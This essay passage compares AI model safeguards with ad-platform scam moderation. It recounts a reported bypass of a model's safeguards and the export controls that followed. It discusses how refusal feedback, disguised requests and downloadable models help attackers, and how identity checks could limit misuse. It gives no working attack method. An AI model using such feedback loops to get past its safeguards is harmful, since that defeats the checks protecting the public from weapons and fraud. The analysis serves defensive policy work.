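On 12 June 2026, three days after Fable 5's release, the US government imposed export controls on it and a related model after learning that Amazon researchers had got past Fable 5's safeguards. The controls barred foreign nationals from accessing the models, and Anthropic couldn't reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. Fable 5 returned on 1 July with a classifier that blocked the reported method more than 99% of the time but also flagged harmless requests more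 often.

Meta has removed over a hundred million scam ads in a year, and no one has shut down its ad system. The reaction to Fable 5 looks excessive by comparison, because Anthropic found that many weaker models could do what the bypass unlocked. But the government had no agreed way to judge how serious the failure was. Anthropic has since drafted a scale that rates a bypass by how much an attacker gains beyond existing tools, how many tasks it works for, and how easy it is to use and to find. A similar scale could help advertising regulators, who often have only the number of ads to go by.

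### How quickly an attacker learns

Both kinds of safeguard give quick feedback. Google names the policy a rejected ad broke, and Anthropic gives software developers a reason when it blocks their requests. In June 2026 Anthropic briefly hid one set of safeguards, which limited the use of Fable 5 for building advanced language models, but reversed this after complaints. Willison (2026) quotes the company's explanation: "Visible safeguards can be probed, so they have to be robust". Anthropic told Fortune (2026) that users might see more false positives while it refined the classifiers.

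Its reversal seems right, because honest users need to know when a system has given them a worse answer. But telling users also helps attackers learn faster, so the defender has to compensate by limiting attempts or linking them.

A fraud ring knows within hours whether an ad brings in money, but someone seeking a biological weapon may get an answer and be unable to tell whether it is correct without laboratory work. Cyberattacks are closer to ads, since an attacker can test the code by running it. Disguising a request can also make the answer worse. When Cunningham and colleagues applied two such disguises to a difficult science test, the model's accuracy fell from 74% to 49% with one and 32% with the other.

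Attackers learn fastest when they have their own copy of the defence, as Tramèr and colleagues did with ad-blocking software. Davies found that AI models that anyone can download were about 15 times easier to compromise than those a company runs itself. Nobody can ban people who use a downloaded model or count their attempts, so two of the main defences no longer work.

### Whether anyone knows who is asking

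Some requests to an AI model, like casino ads, can be acceptable from one person and dangerous from another even when the words are the same. Breaking into a network is a crime unless its owner has hired you to test it. Anthropic says the difference is who is doing the work and under what authorisation. It intends to block such requests in Fable 5 until it has better ways to give access only to people it trusts. OpenAI initially reserved Astra's most advanced cybersecurity features for a small group of testers.

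Ad platforms have an easier job than AI developers. Regulators publish lists of licensed casinos and brokers, but no public register lists who has permission to test a particular network. An AI developer would have to verify both the person and their permission, which may cover only one client for one week. Ad platforms also have experience charging advertisers and tracing accounts that share a payment card, though they don't always use what they know.

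Verifying AI users would probably run into the same problems as verifying advertisers. People could rent out trusted accounts, and attackers refused by one company could turn to another, much as scam ads moved from Taiwan to other countries. Even partial identification can help, though. OpenAI trained Astra to refuse more readily when it has flagged a user as potentially high risk, which makes every later attempt by that user harder without imposing stricter rules on everyone.

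### What the operator earns from a miss

Meta loses a sale each time it blocks a scam ad. An AI developer also charges users who intend harm, but people trying to build weapons must be a tiny share of its customers, and one public failure can take its best model off the market for weeks. The developer therefore has a strong financial reason to catch these users.

Anthropic's other incentives are less healthy. It admitted that it chose hidden safeguards for Fable 5 partly because they let it release the model sooner. The contrast with Meta also holds only for the gravest kinds of misuse. Fraud is far more common than weapons-building, and a scammer who uses a model every day to write fake investment ads brings in steady revenue. Each case does limited harm, so an AI developer's incentives for this kind of misuse look much more like Meta's. Anthropic lists fraud and scams among the topics outside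 the scope of its cybersecurity classifiers, though it uses separate classifiers for some of those topics.
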